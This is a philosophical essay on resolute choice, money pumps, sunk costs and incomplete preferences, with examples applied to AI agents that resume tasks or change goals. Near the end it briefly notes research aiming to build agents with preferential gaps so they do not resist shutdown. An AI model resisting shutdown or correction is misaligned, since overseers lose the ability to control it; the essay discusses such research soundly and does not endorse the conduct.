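This stops an agent from paying to avoid information or to end up back where it started. But the agent can still choose a dominated plan, because decisions that each belong to some undominated plan can combine into a dominated one. Similarly, a traveler who combines the first half of one good route with the second half of another can go a long way around.

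A stronger method works backward while tracking which whole plan each continuation belongs to. Each self gets the continuation it likes best among those that fit together into one of the undominated plans. The result is always undominated, but a later self may have to accept something it likes much less. Jaffray doubts that selves would cooperate without limit, so he also considers selves that accept a continuation only if its value is at most a fixed amount below the best they could otherwise secure. In the $2,400 example, the later self values the risky option at about 95 less than the safe one, so if its tolerance is 50, it will refuse, and the risky plan is no longer available at the start. In some trees no undominated plan survives, and the method fails.

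An agent that gives up separability can sometimes still use dynamic programming. Huntley and Troffaes prove exactly when a backward method still finds the right set of plans. Roughly, an option that the agent rejects at a node must never be part of a best plan for the whole tree, and removing rejected options must not change how the agent judges the others. Some rules that leave options unranked meet these conditions even though they violate separability. The preferences in the $2,400 example don't meet them, because the option the agent would reject at the later node belongs to its best plan.

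### Where a plan's authority ends

Resolute choice doesn't give an agent a reason to continue just because it has spent something. The firm's original plan was to switch if the market turned out weak, so a resolute firm switches at node 3 despite the 60 it has spent.

A resolute firm would finish at node 3 if it had a good reason at the outset to plan on finishing. Suppose a customer offers 10 in advance if the firm promises to finish the product whatever the market does. Finishing in a weak market costs the firm 5, and the chance of a weak market is 1 in 2, so the promise has an expected cost of 2.5. Accepting the offer therefore raises the value of starting from 35 to 42.5. If the market turns out weak, a resolute firm keeps its promise and accepts the loss of 5. It would do the same if starting had cost nothing, so the 60 it spent on starting isn't its reason for finishing.

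The theory also doesn't tell agents to keep plans whose assumptions have failed. Verbeek notes that dynamic consistency is plausible only if the agent's information doesn't change unexpectedly along the way. Suppose the agent in the $2,400 example reaches its choice and discovers that the risky option has only a 30-in-34 chance of paying $2,500. Its plan therefore had a 0.30 chance of paying $2,500, not the 0.33 chance it believed when it adopted the plan. With the 5% discount, that plan is worth 712.50, less than the safe plan's 775.20. If the agent had known this, it would have planned to take the safe option, so it can now take the $2,400 without being irresolute. By contrast, learning that the chance event has occurred is no reason to abandon the plan, because the plan was made for that case.

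In *Connections*, a later chapter of his book, McClennen describes resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", how to stay consistent over time when one's way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. An agent that maximizes expected utility, keeps the same preferences and faces only chance events will never want to depart from its best plan, so it doesn't need to be resolute. But it may need to be resolute if other people respond to what they expect it to do, as the billionaire and the customer do.

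An AI agent that resumes a task from a summary may not be able to tell that the reason for its plan no longer holds. Suppose it planned to rewrite the payment system because the old code depended on software that was about to lose support, and the supplier has since extended support by ten years. If the summary contains only "finish the rewrite", the agent won't know that it should plan again.

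## How an agent could be made to keep its plan, and whether that is rational

On Lotito's reading of McClennen, the resolute agent in the $2,400 example still wants the certain money it turns down. It knowingly takes the option it likes less, because it treats its first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson instead takes McClennen to mean that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. He thinks resolute choice stops seeming plausible once someone spells out what happens inside the agent at the later node, and he rejects all six such accounts he finds in the literature.

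### Paying for what you could have kept

Gustafsson responds to people who use resolute choice to escape money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had taken another available option. In his example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
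| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

You prefer contract A to contract B because A is more prestigious and pays only a little less, and you prefer B to contract C for the same reason. But you prefer C to A because C pays a lot more. These preferences are cyclic, so whichever contract you hold, you like another one better. Suppose you start with A. The dean lets you swap A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for another $20, so you end up with the contract you started with and $60 less.

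A sophisticated agent that knows what the dean is up to will stop after the first swap. It predicts that it would pay for the third one, so a second swap would in effect exchange C for A at a cost of $40, and it prefers C. But the dean can defeat this foresight by asking for his money first:

```
First offer
├─ pay $20 and sign A now
└─ refuse ─ Second offer
            ├─ sign B
            └─ refuse ─ Third offer
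                        ├─ sign C
                        └─ refuse, and keep A for nothing
```

At the third offer you would sign C, since you prefer it to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore get you C, so you would sign B. This means that refusing to pay at the first offer would get you B. You would rather have A, even for $20, so you pay for a contract you could have kept for free. Gustafsson shows that if your preferences stay the same when every outcome improves by a penny, a longer series of offers could cost you more than $1 million.

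Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight assumed that an agent would still trust its own rationality at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this weakness by using trees like the dean's, in which the choice that follows from backward induction always ends the series.

Following a plan to refuse all three offers would stop the dean and leave you with A and your $20. The plan is hard to keep at the third offer, because you hold A and prefer C. On one of the six readings, an agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it, so you would accept the third offer. The other five all lead you to refuse it, in different ways.

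### Acting against preference

Perhaps you still prefer C at the third offer but keep A because you planned to. Gustafsson objects that your preferences between final outcomes already reflect everything you care about. If you would rather have C, all things considered, nothing else could make keeping A rational.

By Gauthier's test, the plan has benefited you, because without it you would have paid $20 for A. Gustafsson, following Bratman, replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the third offer, you are choosing between A and C, and you prefer C.

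The philosopher Johanna Thoma has a better reply for agents that choose between gambles. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), she asks whether an agent values a gamble for itself or only for its possible outcomes. She imagines the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he eats, choosing between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Either choice seems rational, because neither clearly serves his desire for cookies better. Thoma draws on Lara Buchak, who argues that agents with the same goals can rationally differ in how much risk they accept. Buchak defends such agents against critics in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

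If only outcomes matter, the agent in the $2,400 example may take the risky option even though it prefers the safe one, since either is an acceptable way to pursue money. But paying the entrepreneur's $5 fee would leave it worse off whatever happens. Thoma concludes that rationality seems to require acting against a preference when doing so avoids such a loss and the risk isn't extreme.

This doesn't yet help with the dean, because his contracts are outcomes, not gambles. But Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that even a preference between outcomes is an attempt to sum up simpler desires, such as those for money and prestige. Several rankings may sum them up equally well. If one of them puts A above C, you can keep A without failing to get what you want, even though the ranking you happen to have puts C first. Paying $20 for A is different, because you give up money and get nothing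 for it.

Thoma can therefore agree that your preference takes everything into account but deny that it is the only acceptable ranking that does. Her reply requires a second acceptable ranking, so it would not excuse keeping A if your desires clearly favored C over A.

### Changing the preference

As Gustafsson reads McClennen, adopting the plan changes your preferences. By the third offer you prefer A to C, so you aren't tempted to abandon the plan. Gustafsson agrees that this would save your $20, but he thinks it supports his own conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational. If you have to give them up to avoid paying for nothing, they seem irrational.

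He adds that an agent that can revise its preferences faces a different problem from the dean's original one, because it has an extra option at the first offer. That option may have a price. Suppose you can change your preferences only by seeing a hypnotist who charges $30. Before seeing the hypnotist, you would rather pay the dean $20, so you do.

Thoma points out that an agent could change its preferences just for the dean and keep its cyclic ones the rest of the time. If its desires support both sets of preferences, switching between them doesn't show that the cyclic ones were irrational, any more than ordering tea today shows that yesterday's coffee was a mistake. But some agents want to choose consistently across situations. Changing their preferences for the dean would frustrate that desire, and so would occasionally acting against their preferences. Thoma thinks the money pump gives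 only agents with this desire a reason to avoid cyclic preferences.

### Removing the other options

Planning might instead make you unable to sign C. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of what plans do. The dean is still holding out the contract, and you could still take it. If something did prevent you, it would be like the ropes that hold Odysseus to the mast. Using such ropes is an additional option at the start, and it may have drawbacks. McClennen has little reason to defend this reading, because he wanted resolute choice to spare agents those drawbacks.

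The reading is more realistic for software, because an engineer can withdraw an agent's authority to sign any contract except A. The agent will then keep A even if it prefers another contract. Gustafsson could fairly say that the engineer has changed the decision tree, but the engineer may want to change it.

### Wanting to keep the plan

In 1997 McClennen suggested that a resolute agent has a second-order preference, a preference about which of its preferences it acts on. At the third offer the agent would still like C better than A, but it would also want to be steadfast, so it would keep A. Gustafsson replies that being steadfast is then one of the things the agent cares about. If it cares about this enough to turn down C, it prefers to keep A, all things considered, and there is no longer a conflict between its first-order and second-order preferences.

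People have preferences about their preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette. But this second level doesn't seem to help determine what you should do when the dean offers you C. Gustafsson finds a version that needs only one level of preferences, both in McClennen's later work and in Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989).

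In this version, the outcomes include whether you kept your plan. At the third offer, you choose between getting A while keeping your plan and getting C while abandoning it, and you prefer the first. You don't have to act against a preference or lose an option, and apart from the plan, you still prefer C to A.

Gustafsson asks why you would care about the plan by then. You adopted it to avoid paying $20, and the dean is no longer asking for $20. Even when you adopted it, you would have been happier with C than with A. He thinks that a past decision alone gives you no reason to stick to it, and that it is therefore irrational to care about the plan for its own sake.

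### A lost opportunity as a sunk cost

Another thing you might care about is not being money pumped. In the dean's first series, he charges you for each swap. After two swaps you hold B, and he offers you A for $20. You prefer A at that price, but you hate the thought of paying for the contract you started with, so you refuse.

Gustafsson says that your chance to keep A for free is now a sunk cost. Suppose a colleague has as much money as you and also holds B, but has never held A. She shares your preferences about the contracts, so she pays the $20. If you refuse to pay only because you once had A, you differ from her in the same way that someone who bought an opera ticket differs from someone who found one. You resolved not to be pumped because you didn't want to waste anything, but now you are letting a loss you can't undo stop you from making a trade that would be good for you.

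A defender can answer that you should have avoided this situation by refusing to pay at the first offer. When the dean asks for his money first, you haven't lost anything at that point, so you can refuse without honoring a sunk cost. Gustafsson replies that once you have refused, the later offers can't pump you, so a dislike of being pumped gives you no reason to turn down B or C, and you would sign B. If you know this at the first offer, you know that you won't keep A for free, and you should treat the opportunity to do so as a cost that "will be sunk". Refusing to pay would only get you B, and you would rather pay $20 for A.

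This objection is convincing against an agent that cares only about not being pumped, but much less so against one that cares about keeping its plan. That agent would also turn down B and C and end up with A for free, so it would have no lost opportunity to honor. An agent can be loyal to a plan without caring about a loss, just as a firm can keep to a budget cap without honoring what it has spent. Gustafsson's only remaining objection to this agent is that a past decision isn't worth caring about.

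### The mother's coin toss

Both objections assume that your choice shouldn't depend on anything in the past that doesn't affect what you can now get. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina complains that such arguments assume the "very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Non-expected utility maximizers are agents, like the one in the $2,400 example, whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

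Gustafsson needs more than separability here, because an agent that cares about its plan can satisfy separability if outcomes can include whether it kept the plan. He also needs a premise about which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, and he acknowledges that a purely formal decision theory would have no such restriction. He excludes the plan on the grounds that its purpose has passed, but someone who already thinks that the past can matter has no reason to accept this.

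Machina has an example in which it does seem to matter. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to either. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail gets the treat, and the mother now prefers to give it to her.

Suppose the mother assigns a value of 10 to either child getting the treat, and another 2 to choosing fairly. Before the toss, giving the treat to either child is worth 10 and tossing the coin is worth 12. If she ignored the toss once the coin had landed, she would face the same choice again and toss again each time, so nobody would ever get the treat. Because she takes the toss into account, giving the treat to Abigail, who won, is worth 12 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 10. She could still give it to either child, so the difference in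 value comes from the past toss.

Gustafsson accepts her preference but denies that she is considering a part of the tree she can no longer reach. In his view, because she cares about fairness, Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss the economist Peter Diamond's version of the case, which Machina adapted, and offer an account of what she values. They suggest that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. With the figures above, each child's half-chance would be worth 6, which is more than half of the treat's value of 10. They leave open whether this value belongs in the description of the outcomes.

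Gustafsson's answer explains the mother's choice, but it also means that an outcome can include a past event that no longer affects what anyone can get. He therefore can't dismiss plan-keeping just because the plan is in the past, and has to show that it matters less than fairness. This is easy enough with the dean's contracts, because nobody has a complaint if you sign C, whereas Abigail would have one if her mother gave the treat to Benjamin after the coin landed heads. But if you had promised another candidate that you would leave C for him, he would have a complaint too.

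The $2,400 gamble is a harder case. If a risk the agent has already run can still matter, as Machina thinks, the agent has a reason to take the risky option besides loyalty to its earlier decision. But Thoma shows that letting agents value gambles for their own sake causes a problem. In her example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. He could add a free extra piece to one friend's prize, but refuses because that would make the gamble less equal. His refusal makes the result worse if that friend wins and no better if the other does. If refusing can be rational, then in principle so can paying for nothing, and McClennen can't assume that an agent has chosen badly because it ends up $5 poorer whatever happens. Machina's defense of resolute agents therefore weakens McClennen's.

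### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Gustafsson asks whether the agent's act or its preferences are rational. Someone designing an AI agent can also ask which disposition to give it. You can't decide not to want C when the dean offers it, but before the agent meets the dean, a designer can decide whether it will want C. Gustafsson says the original problem doesn't include options such as changing what the agent wants or removing its authority to sign, but a designer ordinarily has them. These options have drawbacks, which the designer can weigh against what the dean would take.

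It can be worth training an agent to keep its plan even if keeping it is irrational. Suppose it costs $5 to train an agent to refuse all the dean's offers, and the agent would otherwise pay him $20. The training saves $15, but that does not show that Gustafsson is wrong to say the agent acts irrationally when it turns down C.

But a designer who can choose the agent's disposition can usually choose its preferences too. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, doesn't need a plan to resist the dean, and it is also safe from anyone else who tries the same trick. So the dean example gives a designer little reason to build a resolute agent.

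There is more reason to do so when the preferences belong to a user. Suppose a user with the preferences in the $2,400 example asks an agent to choose for her. A designer who changed those preferences would be replacing her attitude to risk with his own. An agent that reliably follows the risky plan does what she wanted at the outset, and she doesn't have to pay anyone to enforce it. But once the chance event has occurred, she would rather have the safe option. The designer has to decide whether the agent should follow her earlier preference or her later one, and he can't settle that with a theory of rational action for the agent.

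It also matters how the designer gets the agent to keep its plan. An agent that dislikes being money-pumped may behave badly after a mistake. Suppose it books a flight, misses the deadline for free changes, and then finds a better flight it could switch to for $20. The user would gladly pay, but the agent refuses because it could have switched for free earlier. An agent that cares about keeping its plan wouldn't have this problem unless its plan ruled out the change.

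Training an agent to act against its preferences might be less reliable than changing its preferences or limiting its authority. The agent would still prefer C at the third offer, and if it can reason about its own choices, it might come to agree with Gustafsson and sign. An agent that no longer wants C would have no reason to sign it, and an agent without the authority to sign C would keep A even if it agreed with Gustafsson.

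## Keeping to a plan when the options cannot be ranked

At the dean's third offer, you can keep your plan only by turning down a contract you prefer. Keeping a plan is easier to defend when you have no preference between keeping it and abandoning it. *Are intentions reasons?* (Broome 2001) gives the example of the biblical Abraham, whom God has ordered to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving his son, so he may do either. He sets out, and at the foot of the mountain he still can't rank the two, so he may turn back. But by then Isaac has lost his trust in him. If Abraham turns back, he will be worse off than if he had never left home, although neither choice went against his preferences.

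Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac, but that doesn't mean he is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains the difference by adding a dollar to one option. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in one pot will make you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg probably won't decide it for you. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and your preferences are incomplete.

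Thornley credits the general form of Abraham's problem to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In it, option A− is slightly worse than option A, and the agent has a preferential gap between option B and each of them.

```
Node 1
├─ A   (stay home)
└─ Node 2
   ├─ B   (go through with it)
   └─ A−  (turn back)
```

At node 2, the agent's preferences leave the choice open, so the agent can follow its earlier decision without going against a preference. The case for honoring past choices is therefore stronger here than in the earlier examples.

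Broome thinks rationality requires you to act on an intention unless you repudiate it. If Abraham wandered home while still intending to obey God, he would be irrational. But Broome doesn't think the intention gives Abraham a reason to go on, because if it did, people could justify a bad act just by deciding to do it. He also thinks you can repudiate an intention without any reason, so Abraham can change his mind at the mountain, go home and suffer the loss without breaking Broome's requirement.

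### Rules that prevent the loss

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a stricter rule, which Gustafsson calls the conservative approach. Under this rule, once you adopt a plan, you follow it unless you prefer not to. It didn't help with the dean, but it does help Abraham. At node 1 he can plan on A or B, but he has no reason to plan on A−, since A is better. If he plans on B, he will not prefer A− to B at node 2, so he will follow his plan.

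Thornley's rule refers to rejected options instead of plans. Under it, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Abraham turned down A when he left home, so he can't choose A− and chooses B instead.

Thornley argues that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what choices it will face, and that it can predict what it will do. Suppose it turns down A and reaches a node where it must choose X or Y. With foresight, it would have gone there only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The rule would force it to act against its preferences if it excluded X for being worse than A and the agent preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have gone to that node.

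The proof depends on the agent foreseeing which options it will have. If Abraham reached the mountain and found that he could no longer go on, his only options would be A− and perhaps some worse ways of getting home. Taken literally, Thornley's rule would forbid all of these. But he should obviously take A−, so the rule needs an exception for options that have unexpectedly disappeared.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still do. If there are several, it discards any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier, and picks freely from the rest. For example, Abraham can choose A or B at node 1. At node 2, B and A− are both acceptable, but A− is worse than A, which was available at node 1, so he chooses B.

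The rules differ in what they require the agent to remember, and in what happens if it reaches node 2 without having decided what to do there:

| Rule | What the agent must remember | Choice at node 2 if it planned on B | Choice at node 2 if it had no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative approach | Its plan | B | B or A− |
| Thornley's rule | The options it turned down | B | B |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | The plans it once had available | B | B |

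An AI agent that resumes its work from a summary may lack the information it needs to keep to a plan. Suppose a user has not said how to weigh speed against ease of maintenance, and the agent can't rank repairing her payment system against rewriting it. It starts the rewrite. If its summary records neither the plan nor the rejected repair, it may switch to the repair halfway through and deliver a repair it could have finished sooner and with less work.

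Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents such losses in much more complicated trees. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never in fact accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He allows preferences to be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one. Under this condition, an agent that looks only at its present choice and knows what each option will bring is already unexploitable. But it isn't opportunistic, because it may still set out and turn back like Abraham.

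To be opportunistic, the agent has to look ahead. Petersen shows that a naive agent using his rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another that was available at the outset. This also holds when there are chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. For sophisticated agents, he uses Rabinowicz's method, in which the agent solves the decision tree once for each way of breaking a tie and then picks the solution it likes best. This method can fail if the agent compares options only by what it can still reach. Petersen proves that it works with his rule, even if someone sets the probabilities by predicting what the agent will do later. A resolute agent needs no separate proof, because it picks an undominated plan and carries it out.

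These theorems describe what happens to an agent that follows the rule, but they don't show that an agent that breaks it at node 2 is irrational.

### Should an option that has gone still count?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that choosing A− at node 2 is not irrational. As in the dean's case, he calls the lost chance to have A "just a sunk cost". An agent that ends up with A− should regret leaving A at node 1, but it has no reason to regret its choice at node 2, where it only passed up B, which it didn't prefer to A−.

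Gustafsson concludes that Abraham's mistake was to set out. Leaving A and then taking A− is irrational as a whole, so at least one of those choices must be irrational. Under separability, it can't be the choice at node 2, so it must be the choice at node 1. Gustafsson also thinks that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So Abraham should stay home, even if he is certain that he would go through with the sacrifice. Gustafsson acknowledges that this may seem puzzling.

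An agent that takes this precaution is safe in Abraham's tree, but Gustafsson constructs a longer tree in which the precaution leaves the agent worse off. Each minus sign makes an outcome slightly worse, and the agent has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B.

```
Node 1
├─ A−
└─ Node 2
   ├─ A−−
   └─ Node 3
      ├─ B
      └─ Node 4
         ├─ B−
         └─ A
```

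At node 4 the agent might choose either option. Continuing from node 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything it prefers to B. So at node 3 it would take B. At node 2 it would therefore be choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. Continuing from node 1 could then leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get it anything it prefers to A−. So the cautious agent takes A− at node 1, although it could have had A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson infers that preferential gaps are irrational.

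An agent that follows the conservative approach can plan to get A and succeed, since it never prefers to leave the plan. Gustafsson objects, as he did about the dean, that the reason for the plan no longer applies at node 4. The agent presumably ruled out B− only because B was better, and B is no longer available.

This is a good argument that choosing B− at node 4 wouldn't be irrational, but it doesn't show anything wrong with choosing A. The agent has to settle the choice somehow. It could toss a coin without having a reason to favor heads, and it can just as well consult its history, which keeps it from paying for A−. Unlike you at the dean's third offer, it doesn't go against any preference by doing this. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also defends incomplete preferences, using a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari that you can't compare. He concludes that agents with such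 preferences can choose rationally over time, and that the relation between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume.

Gustafsson can still insist that rationality does not require following any rule of this kind. He would then say that Abraham acts irrationally by leaving home, however reliably he follows his rule. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject separability or another premise of the argument.

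In an online exchange, Gustafsson told Thornley that Thornley's rule was a version of the conservative approach and that the earlier availability of A "should not concern you at node 2". He added that an agent could also avoid the loss by completing its preferences, so the threat of a loss isn't by itself a reason to adopt the rule.

Thornley answered that he was arguing about what advanced AI agents will do, not about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that such agents will act as expected utility maximizers, because otherwise they would follow plans that are worse than others available to them. An agent with preferential gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer, but it avoids those losses if it follows Thornley's rule. He was willing to grant that the agent has no reason to exclude A− at node 2. He only needs to show that it might exclude A−, and people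 have an obvious reason to build or train an agent that does. Gustafsson's point that there are two ways to avoid the loss helps Thornley, because one can't infer that an agent will take one of them when the other is open.

### Do the gaps close over time?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with preferential gaps has an incentive to close them. They imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

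Suppose John and David start with a mushroom pizza on 25 evenings out of 100 and an anchovy pizza on the other 75. On mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so they eat what they started with. But they could sign a contract beforehand in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of 1 in 3, decided by a single random draw.

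| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| With the contract, on average | 0 | 75 | 25 |

The contract in effect turns 25 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones, which both prefer. After the draw, a single utility function can describe the pair's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences will tend to commit itself to more complete ones.

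John and David lose out partly because of how they trade. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, points out that agents with incomplete judgments can avoid ending up worse off than they began by keeping what they have unless someone offers them a clear improvement, though they may miss a gain. Under this rule, if John and David hold a mushroom pizza, they will refuse to swap it for anchovy even if they know they can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni.

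Thornley's broader Caprice Rule deals with this by treating the agent's incomplete preferences as several rankings, like John's and David's. The agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence would have a result that is better on at least one ranking and no worse on any. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Under this rule, the pair would give up the mushroom pizza and end up with anchovy or pepperoni, without signing anything.

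To use the Caprice Rule, an agent needs some idea of which trades are coming. If it has no idea that pepperoni will be on offer, it may keep the mushroom pizza. But then it also has no motive to sign a contract, because it doesn't know what it is missing. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works best when someone with more foresight shapes the agent's preferences in advance. They acknowledge that the pair in their example look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading, and suggest that this fits an agent whose preferences come from a designer or from training.

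The rules that prevent losses also restrict later choices. Once Abraham has left home, he must choose B over A−, as if he preferred B. One worry is that these restrictions will accumulate until the agent acts as though it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. Thornley accepts that it could happen, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time.

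In a part written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that keeping to a plan doesn't give an agent a preference between options it can't rank when the agent knows the decision tree, or at least the probabilities. He imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could equally well have gone the other way, so we can't infer that it prefers hay.

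Petersen proves that if the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought, but the extra branches contain only outcomes it already knew it could get, its choice among the best of them stays as open as before. New outcomes can restrict its choice. Suppose an agent turns down A for B, thinks it has finished, and is then unexpectedly offered A− in exchange for B. It must refuse, although it can't rank A− against B. But Petersen also proves that if outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can rank all outcomes within a class but none across classes, the best outcome in each class always remains open. So with two classes, at least two outcomes stay open however many choices the agent makes.

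Many ordinary gaps don't fit this condition. You may be unable to rank the egg against the album, but you would surely prefer either one to the egg with a bill for $1 million. Because you can rank that third option against both of the others, the options don't divide into separate classes. Another of Petersen's results, which doesn't need the classes, guarantees an open choice between outcomes that the agent can't rank, provided the agent doesn't prefer any other outcome to either of them.

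Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent closes the gaps in its preferences at the start, when it picks one of the permissible plans. From then on, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. He thinks an agent's actual behavior matters for controlling it, not which other plans it could permissibly have picked.

He is right about a single run, since an observer who sees an agent end up with B can always suppose that it liked B best all along. But repeated offers can reveal a preferential gap. In Thornley's test, the agent first picks A over B and then agrees to swap A for B, so it apparently prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would then trade B for A plus a dollar. If it refuses, it has such a gap, and no complete ranking explains its choices, unless its preferences changed along the way or it cares about the swaps themselves. The difference between indifference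 and a gap matters to Thornley because he wants to use gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

### When the expense settles an unranked choice

People also have to choose between options they can't rank, and Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, argue that this explains several supposed mistakes, including the sunk cost effect. They find it implausible that people can rank every pair of options, and they aren't convinced that people should be able to. According to IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), Sher and colleagues suggest that people stick with an arbitrary choice for good reasons, since this keeps their choices consistent and replaces uncertainty with stability.

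Thornley's rule shows how a past expense could matter in such a case. Suppose the scuba holiday and the safari each cost $1,000, and you can't rank them even if one costs $100 more. You pay a nonrefundable $100 deposit on the safari. If you then switched to scuba diving, you would have spent $1,100 on a holiday you could have had for $1,000, so the rule requires you to go on the safari. If the deposit had been refundable, you could have switched without breaking the rule. You stay with the safari because of money you can't get back, which is honoring a sunk cost.

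Someone who never had the chance to go scuba diving for $1,000, but now has the same two options and the same amount of money left, could choose either holiday. According to separability, you should be just as free to choose. But you give up nothing you prefer by sticking with what you paid for, unlike the opera-goer who would rather stay home. And if you kept switching between the two holidays, you could lose a deposit each time.

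Under this argument, losing $500 gives you no stronger reason to stay than losing $1, which would already be enough to rule out the switch. The argument therefore can't explain why someone would persist more stubbornly after spending more. It also doesn't apply to people who can rank their options. The firm at node 3 prefers 30 to 25, so the argument gives it no reason to consider the 60 it has already spent.

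IESE Business School's examples don't separate these cases. The school contrasts Concorde with the Lisa, an expensive Apple computer that failed in 1983 but whose graphical interface Apple used in the Macintosh a year later. If continuing to develop the Lisa was wise, what Apple learned is enough to explain why. Supporting the argument from incomplete preferences would require a case where the managers could not rank continuing against switching, and where switching would have left them with a worse version of something they had already turned down.

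## When an agent's goal changes partway through a task

An agent usually keeps to a plan because it still has the goal the plan serves. Sometimes the goal disappears before the work is finished, because a user changes her mind or further training changes what the agent cares about. The agent then has a half-finished job that it would not start today. Does the old goal give it any reason to finish?

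### A new instruction under the same final goal

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert 100 files to format Y. After it has converted 70, she says she needs format Z instead. Each conversion takes a minute, and converting to Z takes the same time from Y as from the original format. If the agent switches at once, it has 100 minutes of work left. If it finishes the Y conversion first, it has 130 minutes left, and the extra 30 conversions are of no use to her.

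The agent's final goal is still to give the user what she wants. It was converting files to Y only because she wanted Y, so the same goal now favors Z. If each file had needed three attempts, the agent would have spent 210 minutes so far instead of 70, but it would still be choosing between 100 more minutes and 130.

Converting files to Y would be worthwhile if it were a faster way to get them to Z. Suppose converting an original file directly to Z takes 10 minutes, while converting it to Y takes 5 and converting Y to Z takes 2. Going through Y takes 7 minutes a file, so the agent should convert the other 30 to Y first. It should also go through Y if it hasn't converted any files yet.

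The user may also have changed her instruction because she misjudged how much work was left. Suppose she would accept up to 50 extra minutes of the agent's time to have the files in Z instead of Y. If she thinks either format will take another 100 minutes, she will ask for Z. But Y needs only 30 more minutes, so Z would take 70 minutes longer and she would do better to accept Y. The agent should tell her this and let her decide.

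Now suppose the files run the user's website, which goes down whenever the folder contains a mix of formats. The site is therefore down when she asks for Z. The agent can make the Z files in a separate folder and swap them in when all 100 are ready, but until then the site will work only if the old folder is all in one format. The agent can also restore the original files from a backup in 5 minutes. For the user, each minute of downtime is as bad as two minutes of the agent's work.

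| What the agent does first | Work (minutes) | Downtime (minutes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on Z | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Finishes converting to Y | 130 | 30 | 190 |
| Restores the originals | 105 | 5 | 115 |

The agent should undo its 70 conversions by restoring the originals. If it had no backup, it should finish converting to Y, even though nobody wants the files in Y anymore. In both cases it has a reason to tidy up because the user still wants a working website. An agent that found the folder in this state, having converted none of the files itself, would have the same reason, so the effort already spent doesn't matter.

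### Whether an abandoned goal still has a claim

Suppose instead that the agent wanted the files in Y as an end in itself, and that further training has made it want them in Z as an end in itself. The arithmetic is the same, since files in Y have no value under the new goal. But the agent can't justify the switch by its original goal, as it could when only the instruction changed, because the switch now works against that goal.

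Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly as it arises in people. Derek Parfit recalled that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and that this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. If an agent instead wants files in Y only for as long as it has that desire, the desire gives it no reason to continue after the change.

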